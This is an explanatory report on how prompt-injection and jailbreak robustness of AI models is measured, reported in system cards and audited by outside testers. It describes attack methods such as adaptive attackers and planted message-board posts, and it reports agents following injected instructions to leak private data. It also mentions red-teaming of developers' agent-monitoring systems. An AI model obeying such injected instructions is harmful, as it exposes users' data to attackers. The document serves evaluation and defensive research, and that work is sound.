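The model behind a name can also change. Providers often offer an alias, a general name for a particular snapshot, which they can later switch to a different snapshot. Software from an intermediary can also show the wrong name. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* told users of its automation software that their existing workflows might still display the name of a retired model but would send requests to GPT-4.1. A tester who copied that name from the screen would have recorded the wrong model.

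Safeguards are even harder to track, because a provider can update a filter without changing the model or announcing anything. In Chao and colleagues' tests, a popular jailbreak template succeeded on 90% of requests to the open model Vicuna and on none to either GPT model. They thought OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so well known, but they could not confirm this. If they were right, anyone who had measured the template's success before the block could not have reproduced the result afterwards, even with the same prompts and settings.

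The same prompt can produce different replies even if nothing has changed. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation, but small rounding differences in the provider's computers can still change which word the model produces. Anyone repeating a test should therefore look for a similar success rate rather than identical transcripts. If 20 of 1,000 independent attacks succeed the first time and 30 the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. If 50 succeed the second time, something has probably changed, and the dates and version numbers are the first records to check.

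### Drift and correction in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures published at launch. It also warns that OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

Rerunning the older models on the current tests is the right way to find out whether Astra is an improvement. But it means two cards can give different scores for what seems to be the same model, without an error in either. A reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the grader. Giving the exact version and test date beside each figure would help.

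The card also has a public change log. OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026, and six days later removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. On September 22, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also noted updates to some of its alignment evaluations and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

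None of these corrections involved an attack success rate, but a misconfigured security test could produce a wrong score just as easily. The log is valuable because readers can see that a number has changed, but the HealthBench entry doesn't give the old scores or explain the misconfiguration. Someone who had relied on those scores would need a saved copy of the card to work out whether the correction mattered.

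### Open and held-out test sets

Publishing the attacks makes a test easier to check but also easier to train for. Chao and colleagues offer their archive as training data, since training on known jailbreaks can make models more resistant. But a model trained on the archive will do better on those attacks than on new ones, so its score on them will overstate its security. A company can also train on the test by accident, if the data it collects from the web includes the published attacks.

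Evertz and colleagues measured this effect by adding some of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

OpenAI reports a larger gap in tests of how well its models attack software. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known flaws, and 5.5% on an internal version that uses flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to the older flaws inflated the public score. This exposure probably explains only part of the gap, because the tasks differ and the public test also measures partial progress towards a working attack.

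A held-out set avoids this problem, but outsiders have to trust its owner. They can't check whether the attacks are strong, whether half of them are copies, or whether the scoring program has a bug like the one in AgentDojo.

Testers have found several compromises, one of which is to publish only part of the test. AgentDojo's tasks, scoring programs and standard attack are public, but the UK and US governments' institutes have not released the stronger attacks they developed together. Outsiders can check how those attacks would be scored, but not the attacks themselves. Another compromise is to keep the source of some attacks out of training. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A model that had learned to resist only the attackers used in training would do worse on that half.

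Refreshing the set of test attacks gives developers less time to train on it. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its competitions in the first half of 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Competition organisers can release each set once they have replaced it, so outsiders can check the old results without weakening the current test.

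Developers can also show the complete records to vetted auditors, who agree to keep the attacks secret and publish only their findings. The public still has to trust the auditor, but an independent auditor has less to gain from a good score than the developer does. The auditor needs the transcripts and scoring code as well as the attacks, or the developer's scoring mistakes will go unnoticed.

The owner of a held-out set can make it easier to trust by publishing a hash of the attacks, the judge's instructions and the scoring code before the test begins. The hash reveals nothing useful about the attacks. When the owner later releases the files, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. A matching hash doesn't show that the attacks were good, but readers can judge that from the released files.

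## What AI developers publish about their own tests

Few customers read attack transcripts or check a hash. Most rely on the system card or a news story about it. Anthropic's newest card, released with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, is 264 pages long (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*) and includes a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers prompt injection in a few paragraphs and two charts. A card's length matters less than whether its results apply to the product the customer will use.

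Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing the model, not to protect users from a stranger who plants instructions in their email, so they aren't evidence that Fable is safer than Mythos for reading hostile mail.

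### What Anthropic's percentages count

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier 2026 model, on four surfaces with an adaptive attacker. Red-teamers also attacked the model live in a one-week bug bounty. As VentureBeat noted, Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that the coding results were worse than for Opus 4.7. Customers needed to know this, since many would have assumed that a newer model was at least as secure as the older one.

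Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. In February, Anthropic's attacker had never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding. Anthropic's models may have become worse during the spring and then partly recovered, but the attacker may also have improved, because Anthropic refines its attacks on earlier models. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is more reliable, because the regression is reported within one card and both models were presumably run on the same test.

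The two coding percentages almost certainly count attempts rather than scenarios. If Anthropic used 40 scenarios, as it later did for Opus 5, the share of scenarios broken would be a multiple of 2.5%. With 200 attempts at each scenario, a rate of 0.41% means about 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. The rate would be the same whether all 33 came from one unusually weak scenario or 33 scenarios failed once each, but an attacker with 200 tries at each goal would achieve 2.5% of the goals in the first case and 82.5% in the second.

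The opening summaries in Anthropic's recent cards mostly compare injection results with those of other models. Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use, and Anthropic called its result on Gray Swan's benchmark the best so far. Anthropic also judged Sonnet 5 an improvement on Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. These comparisons can help existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but new customers need the actual rates, which appear later in the card.

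A launch announcement can also state a comparison more strongly than the system card does. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch announcement, calls it more resistant than Opus 5. That may be a fair summary of the overall results, but it leaves out the possibility that some surfaces did not improve. Anthropic also reports in the card that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated as agents, and warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

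### One model with and without safeguards

The browser test of Opus 4.8 covered 129 environments. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the model without safeguards, and in 0.5% of attempts against a browser product that adds safeguards to the model. If each environment had ten attempts, as in the later test of Opus 5, successes fell from about 406 to six or seven, and the safeguards would have stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

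The lower figure, 0.5%, is much better evidence if the attacker had the full budget against the protected product and could adapt to its safeguards. If the testers instead developed their attacks against the unprotected model and then replayed them with the safeguards on, the safeguards faced only a static test. PIGuard did perfectly in a test of that kind before attackers adapted to it.

The 0.5% figure also applies only to customers who get the safeguards. Anthropic runs them in its own browser products. A company that builds agents on Anthropic's API, the interface through which its software calls the model, can expect that rate only if the same safeguards run there. Until it has confirmed that they do, it should plan for a rate closer to 31.5%.

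Anthropic reports a smaller difference between customers in the Opus 5 card. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Two people who both use Opus 5 may therefore have different protection. The test covered misuse by users, so it doesn't show how much the instructions help against hostile email.

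How much a safeguard helps also depends on the model. OpenAI tested Astra and three older models in simulated email, sales and project software, with and without a confirmation policy, on by default for users, that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful and unintended fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The danger in these tests came from ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions rather than an attacker, but the benefit of injection safeguards may also vary by model. A safeguard that stopped 98% of otherwise successful attacks on Opus 4.8 might stop a much smaller share on a model that already resists the easy ones.

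### OpenAI's internal scores

OpenAI's internal tests report the share of attacks the model resists, rather than the share that succeed. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor resisted 96.23% of indirect injections, so the failure rate for these attacks fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose approach OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist injections. The score therefore partly measures how well Astra learned to resist one family of attackers. OpenAI mentions a held-out attacker for its fixed jailbreaks but not for this test.

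The 99.79% is an average over single queries. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success, which is not many for someone who can send email automatically. OpenAI treats repeated attempts more strictly in the card's test of longer jailbreak conversations, where the model succeeds at a given budget only if it resists every attempt. A chart shows how the result changes as the budget grows. The same kind of chart for indirect injections would be much more useful to the owner of an email assistant than the average.

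Results from Gray Swan's benchmark in the same card suggest that OpenAI's internal attacks were comparatively easy for Astra to resist. Attackers with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of achieving a goal. That chance can't exceed 15 times the average success rate per attempt, so the average rate must have been at least 0.57%. This is nearly three times the internal failure rate, even though the benchmark's attacks date from competitions held months before Astra's release and nobody had tuned them against it.

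The part of the card about communication between agents shows an even larger discrepancy. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board with posts that urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Such posts are indirect injections, although OpenAI doesn't list the test under that heading. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

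Sol would seem nearly defenceless from the 52% result alone, although its internal injection score suggests that it is fairly secure. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to elicit this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. If OpenAI used Sol's own responses to guide the revisions, the test was also biased against Sol, as a competition benchmark is against its targets. OpenAI similarly notes that earlier models do worse on its fixed jailbreaks because attackers wrote the jailbreaks to defeat those models.

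OpenAI used to publish less. In February 2026, VentureBeat found that the system card for GPT-5.2 didn't give attack success rates by surface or for repeated attempts. The card for GPT-5.5 gave only one prompt injection result, a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models were scoring close to the maximum.

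The 0.963 is almost identical to the 96.23% that Astra's predecessor scored on the GPT-Red tests, but comparing them doesn't establish whether the security of OpenAI's models improved, stalled or declined after GPT-5.5. The older score came from known attacks on one surface, while the newer one came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses.

OpenAI added more prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 card after launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The added results show few failures when the attack comes directly through chat and more when it arrives through tools and outside content. Customers who read the card only at launch would have missed these results.

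Astra's scores also don't apply to every GPT-6 model. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that result comes from the same test as Astra's, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra.

### One benchmark in two reports

Both companies' cards include results for the same model on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the Opus 5 card, from July 2026, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Astra card, published six weeks later, OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol, also with 15 attempts.

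The most obvious difference is the set of attacks. Anthropic's result is based on 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's on 1,810. If Anthropic's attacks are a subset of OpenAI's, and everything else was equal, the added attacks must have been considerably harder for Sol to resist.

Given OpenAI's caution about its figures for older models, it may have tested a later version of Sol than Anthropic did. The two companies may also have used different settings, such as how long the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI says Astra's 8.5% came from a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", a saved version of the model with protections on, but doesn't describe Sol's configuration that way. If Sol ran without comparable protections, some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% comes from the safeguards rather than from a more robust model.

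Chance could also explain a gap of seven points. The benchmark contains more than a thousand attacks, but the rate is an average over scenarios, and Anthropic's version came from a competition with 28 scenarios. If Sol always failed in some scenarios and never in others, the choice of scenarios alone would give a 20% rate over 28 scenarios a standard error of 7.6 points. Real results are less extreme, so the true error is probably smaller, but it could easily be several points.

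The two reports therefore don't show that Sol became less secure between July and September, or that either company made a mistake. The larger set of attacks is enough to explain the difference between their figures. The reports also don't support the suspicion that developers make their rivals look bad, because Anthropic reported a better result for Sol than OpenAI did. Nothing in the numbers suggests that OpenAI tried to lower Sol's score, although a developer launching a new model has some reason to want its old one to score poorly, since that makes the improvement look larger.

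Customers can't directly compare Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's card with a Claude model's score in Anthropic's, because the same model, Sol, scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. They could try to use Sol as a common reference, much as medical researchers compare two drugs that were each tested against the same third drug. Astra's rate was about 31.5% of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and applying that ratio to Sol's 20.0% gives an estimated score for Astra of about 6.3% on Anthropic's version.

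That estimate assumes that Astra's advantage over Sol is the same on both sets of attacks, and that both companies tested the same Sol with the same protections. The 6.3% figure may be roughly right if the set of attacks is the only important difference. But if safeguards produced much of Astra's advantage, the estimate would make Astra look too secure in any comparison with a Claude model tested without safeguards. Gray Swan could resolve the uncertainty by running both companies' models on one set of attacks, at the same time and in stated configurations.

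### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's launch documents contain less about prompt injection than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. VentureBeat reported that Google described stronger resistance for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, but gave no number. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers dangerous knowledge about weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, along with exploratory work on misalignment. It does not cover prompt injection, which is reasonable for a framework about severe harm from a model's own capabilities, but customers have to look elsewhere for injection results.

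Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several automated methods that generate hostile text, such as an email, and refine it based on how the model responds. Google then measures how well the text works across many conversations whose contents the attacker doesn't know, so an attack that relies on a lucky guess about one user will fail on most of the others. Google designs these attacks to be as strong as possible, because weak ones are poor evidence of how vulnerable a system is.

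SecurityWeek reported Google's results from testing Gemini against TAP, a method that drafts many attacks, drops the ones that don't work and develops the rest. In an email scenario, TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google presented this as progress, which it was, though few developers have published a worse figure for a new model. The numbers are now more than a generation old and can't be used to estimate how Gemini 4 would do.

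The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach*, the page for its own benchmark, that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in making its benchmark look uniquely strong. If the claim is correct, though, a score of zero on any other benchmark would be weak evidence that the model is secure, since at least one set of attacks works against it.

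VentureBeat found no injection figure in Meta's card either, so a customer has no published rate to start from and will have to run tests or ask Meta for results. The missing figure is not evidence that Meta's models are weak, because Meta may have run tests and kept the results private.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has one injection figure, an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo. It applies to one of the model's two configurations, and the space for the other is blank. In the same table, the rates for user jailbreaks are 0.01 and 0.02. xAI deserves some credit for printing such a poor result beside such good ones. But the table doesn't identify the attack or the version of AgentDojo, and both can change the score substantially.

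The table below lists published results from several developers in their original units.

| Model and test | Attacker | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser, safeguards off | Adaptive | Attempts that succeeded | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, safeguards on | Adaptive | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal indirect test | GPT-Red | Queries in which the model resisted | 99.79% |
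| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark, safeguards on | Attacks from earlier competitions | Goals achieved within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5, connectors | Known attacks | Robustness score | 0.963 |
| Gemini 2.5, email | Adaptive (TAP) | Attacks that succeeded | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.20, AgentDojo | AgentDojo attacks | Attacks that succeeded | 0.33 |

Only the two results for Opus 4.8 come from the same test of the same model. A ranking of the developers based on this table would mostly reflect how difficult their tests were. VentureBeat warned readers that 0.963 and 31.5% look comparable but are not.

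### The cost of publishing a bad number

The same VentureBeat article's headline said that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The article credited Anthropic for its openness, but many people see only the headline. Neither Google nor Meta had supplied such a number, so neither could have received a similar headline. This kind of coverage gives developers a reason to publish less, or to publish only the results with safeguards on.

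Developers have less reason to publish their prompt injection results because customers can't compare the results on a common scale. In theory, staying silent should hurt a developer too, because customers could assume that its attack success rate was terrible. Any developer with a better rate would then gain by publishing it, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. But a developer whose model is broken in 10% of attempts by a strong attacker may look worse than one whose model is broken in 2% of attempts by a weak attacker. Publishing could hurt the first developer more than saying nothing, even if its product is the more secure of the two.

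Developers, including Anthropic, also benefit from publishing detailed results. A high rate of successful attacks without safeguards makes the rate with safeguards look impressive, and it gives customers a reason to buy Anthropic's own browser product rather than build one. A reputation for candour also helps a company that markets itself on safety. These incentives don't make the numbers wrong, but a company that publishes some bad results may still have withheld worse ones.

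Developers also choose which tests to run, when to retire them and which older models to use for comparison. Each choice can be sensible. OpenAI and Anthropic both had good reasons to drop saturated tests, and a new benchmark is often harder than the one it replaces. But a developer could also drop a test because its latest model did badly, and readers of the next system card might not notice. Running the old and new tests together for one release would make this harder and would take little extra work, at least when the old test is a fixed set of test cases.

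The most credible statements in these cards are the ones a developer would have preferred not to make. Examples are Anthropic's report of a coding regression in Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's acknowledgement, near the start of the Astra card, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Such admissions are some evidence that a company reports what it finds, but they can't show what it decided not to test. A customer whose assistant reads email still needs results from a test that used email, an attacker who could adapt, and the safeguards the customer will have.

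## How outsiders test and audit security claims

When outsiders test a product, they can make some of the choices that the developer would otherwise make. How many they make depends on who they are, and customers should know the arrangement before they rely on the result.

| Tester | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Usual access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firm | Developer and firm, by contract | Developer | Whatever the contract grants | Usually the contract, which is confidential |
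| Government institute | The institute, within what the developer agrees to | Taxpayers | Public products, and some models before release | The institute, except for confidential material |
| Academic or independent researcher | The researcher | Grants, donations or an employer | The same as any customer | The researcher |
| Bounty participant | The participant, within the developer's rules | Developer, for each accepted finding | The product, or a test version of it | The bounty's disclosure rules |

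If the maker of the email assistant hires a security firm, the two sides negotiate what the firm will attack, how long it has and what it may say afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations of leading AI developers almost always take place under confidential contracts, whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so readers can't look up the assessors' record or ask them what the contract let them test.

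Government institutes don't need the developer's money, but they need its cooperation to see anything that isn't public. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and CAISI has far fewer resources. According to Brundage and colleagues, governments seldom publish much about these tests, though the UK institute publishes more than most.

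Academics can choose their own questions and publish the results, but they usually attack the same product that customers use. Bounty participants also invent their own attacks, but the developer pays only for findings that qualify under its rules, so participants look mainly for those.

Some testers don't fit neatly into one row of the table. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on Gray Swan's first large competition, has co-authors from the UK institute. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance in July. The alliance brings universities and independent researchers into the developer's own programme. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, takes no money from AI companies but often works inside them by invitation.

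### An audit from scope to publication

An audit checks a developer's claims against evidence that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues want the adversarial part of an audit to resemble a penetration test. Suppose the maker of the email assistant hires a firm to check the maker's claim that version 4.1 leaks private data for fewer than one goal in a hundred.

The software's maker and the outside firm testing it first agree on the scope. If the maker also picks the goals and defines what counts as a leak, the firm may only confirm a number the maker already knew. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Under a narrow contract, for example, a firm that noticed attachments reaching the model without passing through the filter might have to leave that out of its report.

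The maker then gives the evaluators access to resources such as test mailboxes, documents and people who can answer questions. Time is often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators of leading models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, while aviation certification takes months.

The firm should check that it can break the assistant with the filter off, and that the assistant stays the same throughout testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluators. The firm can check for such changes by sending the same small set of prompts every day and looking for a sudden change in the replies.

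The firm then reports privately to the maker, ranking the flaws by severity and suggesting repairs. The maker should have a chance to correct factual errors, for example by pointing out that the firm tested version 4.0 by mistake. But it should not be able to change the conclusions, for example from "the filter failed" to "the filter stopped most attacks".

After the maker repairs the assistant, the firm should retest it with attacks it kept back as well as those it reported. Suppose 40 of the firm's attack emails worked and it told the maker about only 20. If one of the reported emails still works after the repair but 17 of the withheld ones do, the maker has mostly taught the filter to recognise the 20 reported emails. The firm should also resend all 40 to the old version to find out how many had worked only by luck.

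Withholding attacks from the maker is difficult when the maker hosts the assistant, because every email the testing firm sends ends up on the maker's servers, including those the firm leaves out of its report. Brundage and colleagues say that AI companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. The safest retest therefore uses new attacks written by people who have studied the repair.

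Finally, the firm publishes a summary that lists the version, the settings and anything the contract excluded. If the maker removes confidential details, the firm can say whether the removals were reasonable, as METR has done for one safety document after reading the full version. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change, for example when the maker releases version 4.2.

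### What different kinds of access reveal

Most outside testers have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. If such a tester sends the assistant a hostile email and nothing leaks, they can't tell whether the filter caught the email, the model ignored the instruction, or the sending tool was broken. The cause matters to a company that wants to use the same model without the filter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with chat products, where a refusal can come from a moderation system, the model or the user interface.

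A tester with black-box access also can't try more than a tiny share of possible inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that black-box results deserve less confidence because they depend on the techniques the evaluator uses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words or the filter's response to each input. Testers can then run more kinds of automated attack, because they can see when an attempt came close. With white-box access, they can examine the model's weights and all its internal calculations.

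Other useful evidence lies outside the model, and Brundage and colleagues call access to it "outside-the-box". For the email assistant, this evidence could answer questions that more test emails would not. Training records could show whether the maker had trained the assistant on the attacks in the test. A month of filter logs could show how much legitimate mail the filter blocked and whether any real attackers got through. Configuration records could show whether customers have the same filter as the auditor.

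In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. Access to some other evidence has since improved. For a report published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about the companies' control over AI agents.

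METR has also attacked safeguards from inside AI companies. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI in October, which it ran with Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. The testers found several new vulnerabilities at each company. Customers never interact with these monitoring systems, so someone with only a customer's access could not have tested them.

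More access isn't always better, though. To find out whether the email assistant's maker notices an attacker who spreads suspicious requests over several accounts, a tester has to look like an ordinary customer, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, special treatment would spoil the test.

### An outside study of three Claude models

Outsiders can run a large study with only black-box access. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), conducted at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence without Anthropic's involvement, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for jailbreaks. The results are only weak evidence about hostile email, but the paper gives an unusually open account of how its numbers were reached.

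Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and used an automated attacker to try up to four families of attack on them. A fast scoring model flagged possible successes. Five judge models from five companies then assessed each flagged reply, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four classified the reply as harmful.

All three models faced two of the attack families in full, which gives 15,652 attempts per model. One family is adaptive, and each of its attempts is a series of prompts aimed at one request. The other makes a single try without feedback.

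| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive family | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single-try family | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive family, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single-try family, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Both families, all five judges agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

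The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall, but Opus 4.8 did worst on cybersecurity requests. Attackers making those requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and less than 1.2% of the time against either Fable model. Fixed attack templates, which Franco tried only on the two older models, succeeded in 97 of nearly 94,000 attempts.

The most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% of the flagged replies and the strictest only 20.0%, so Franco recalculated the results for every possible voting rule. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under all of them. Fable 5.1 was worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but better when one or two were enough.

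Fable 5 often gave no reply, and Franco argues that this explains most of its advantage over Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a reply, attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against the two models. But those rates cover different sets of attempts, which aren't comparable if Fable 5 mainly failed to answer the most blatant requests. An outsider also can't tell whether an empty reply came from the model, a safeguard or the service that connected Franco to the model. Every request in the study was harmful, so the results don't show how often Fable 5 would fail to answer a legitimate one.

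Franco lists several other limits. People checked only small samples of the judges' decisions. The panel reviewed only replies that the scoring model had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not add any that the model had missed. The tests also left out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a finished product might have. These safeguards would lower the success rates. One of the four attack campaigns covered only some of the requests for the older models, and Franco dropped it for Fable 5.1 after running out of credit.

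The most serious limitation is in the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacker model, which could account for part of the apparent decline. Franco thinks the newer attacker can't explain most of the decline, because a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally in both families. In support, Franco says the gap in the adaptive family was exactly zero once unanswered attempts were excluded. The study's table does show a gap there, 9.74% against 12.07%, though it is far smaller than in the single-try family.

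The assumption of equal effects is also doubtful. An attacker with only one try depends entirely on how well it writes that message, while an adaptive attacker can recover from a poor start. A better writer might therefore gain most in the single-try family, where Fable 5.1 did badly. Another change could have lowered the number of successful attacks counted in Fable 5.1's adaptive test. The attacker model also did the initial scoring, and the panel confirmed 94% of what it flagged, compared with 60% for Fable 5. A scorer that cautious may have missed real successes.

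Franco calls the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would make even the direction more convincing. The evidence that none of the models is immune is much stronger. The panel confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, so that conclusion would be in doubt only if a large share of them were mistakes.

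### Testing without an invitation

An account that sends thousands of harmful requests looks the same to a developer whether its owner is a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and a company can enforce its terms by closing the account or suing. Some companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

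A ban can disrupt more than one of a researcher's projects, because other work may depend on the same account. In informal discussions between Longpre, colleagues and other researchers in the field, some said they chose milder topics to avoid trouble or shared findings only with close contacts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, describe an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. If they are right, published research will tend to understate the worst problems, since those are the riskiest to study.

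Criminal law adds to the uncertainty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and testers who break a service's terms may fear that their access no longer counts as authorised. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges under the act for good-faith security research. The department's definition covers testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, but it doesn't clearly cover checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

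Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or set up a transparent appeals process for researchers whose accounts they suspend. Either option would be fairer than the companies' own researcher access programmes, which Longpre and colleagues criticise for favouring well-connected people.

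Criminals might pose as researchers. This is a weak argument against the legal protection, because a company can review what someone did and then decide whether its promise applies. The argument is stronger against exempting accounts in advance, since criminals can take over even an honest researcher's account. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. An appeals process avoids most of this risk, but it doesn't help a researcher whose account stays closed until the study is out of date.

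Developers have since accepted some outside testing that older security programmes excluded. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and pays for some of their findings. In March 2026, it opened a second bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). This fills part of the gap that Longpre and colleagues identified, but OpenAI still decides which problems qualify.

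In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt the terms declare good-faith research authorised and promise not to take legal action over such research. The terms don't protect researchers from companies that haven't adopted them. The same month, Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers and governments to introduce safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers.

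### Whom the auditor depends on

An invited auditor avoids these legal risks but may come to depend on the company that invited it. The best-known example is the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in an accounting scandal. Because of the consulting, Andersen was checking work it had helped to design.

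Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for AI audits, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers have good reason to want accurate results, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, and those may not include the harm to a user whose private letters leak. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet, because little evidence shows how well they work. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits.

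An auditor that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them for access. METR is funded by donations and accepts none from employees of leading AI companies, but it uses the companies' models for free and needs their permission for most of its work inside them. A company could withdraw that permission after a harsh report, even though it cannot cut METR's budget.

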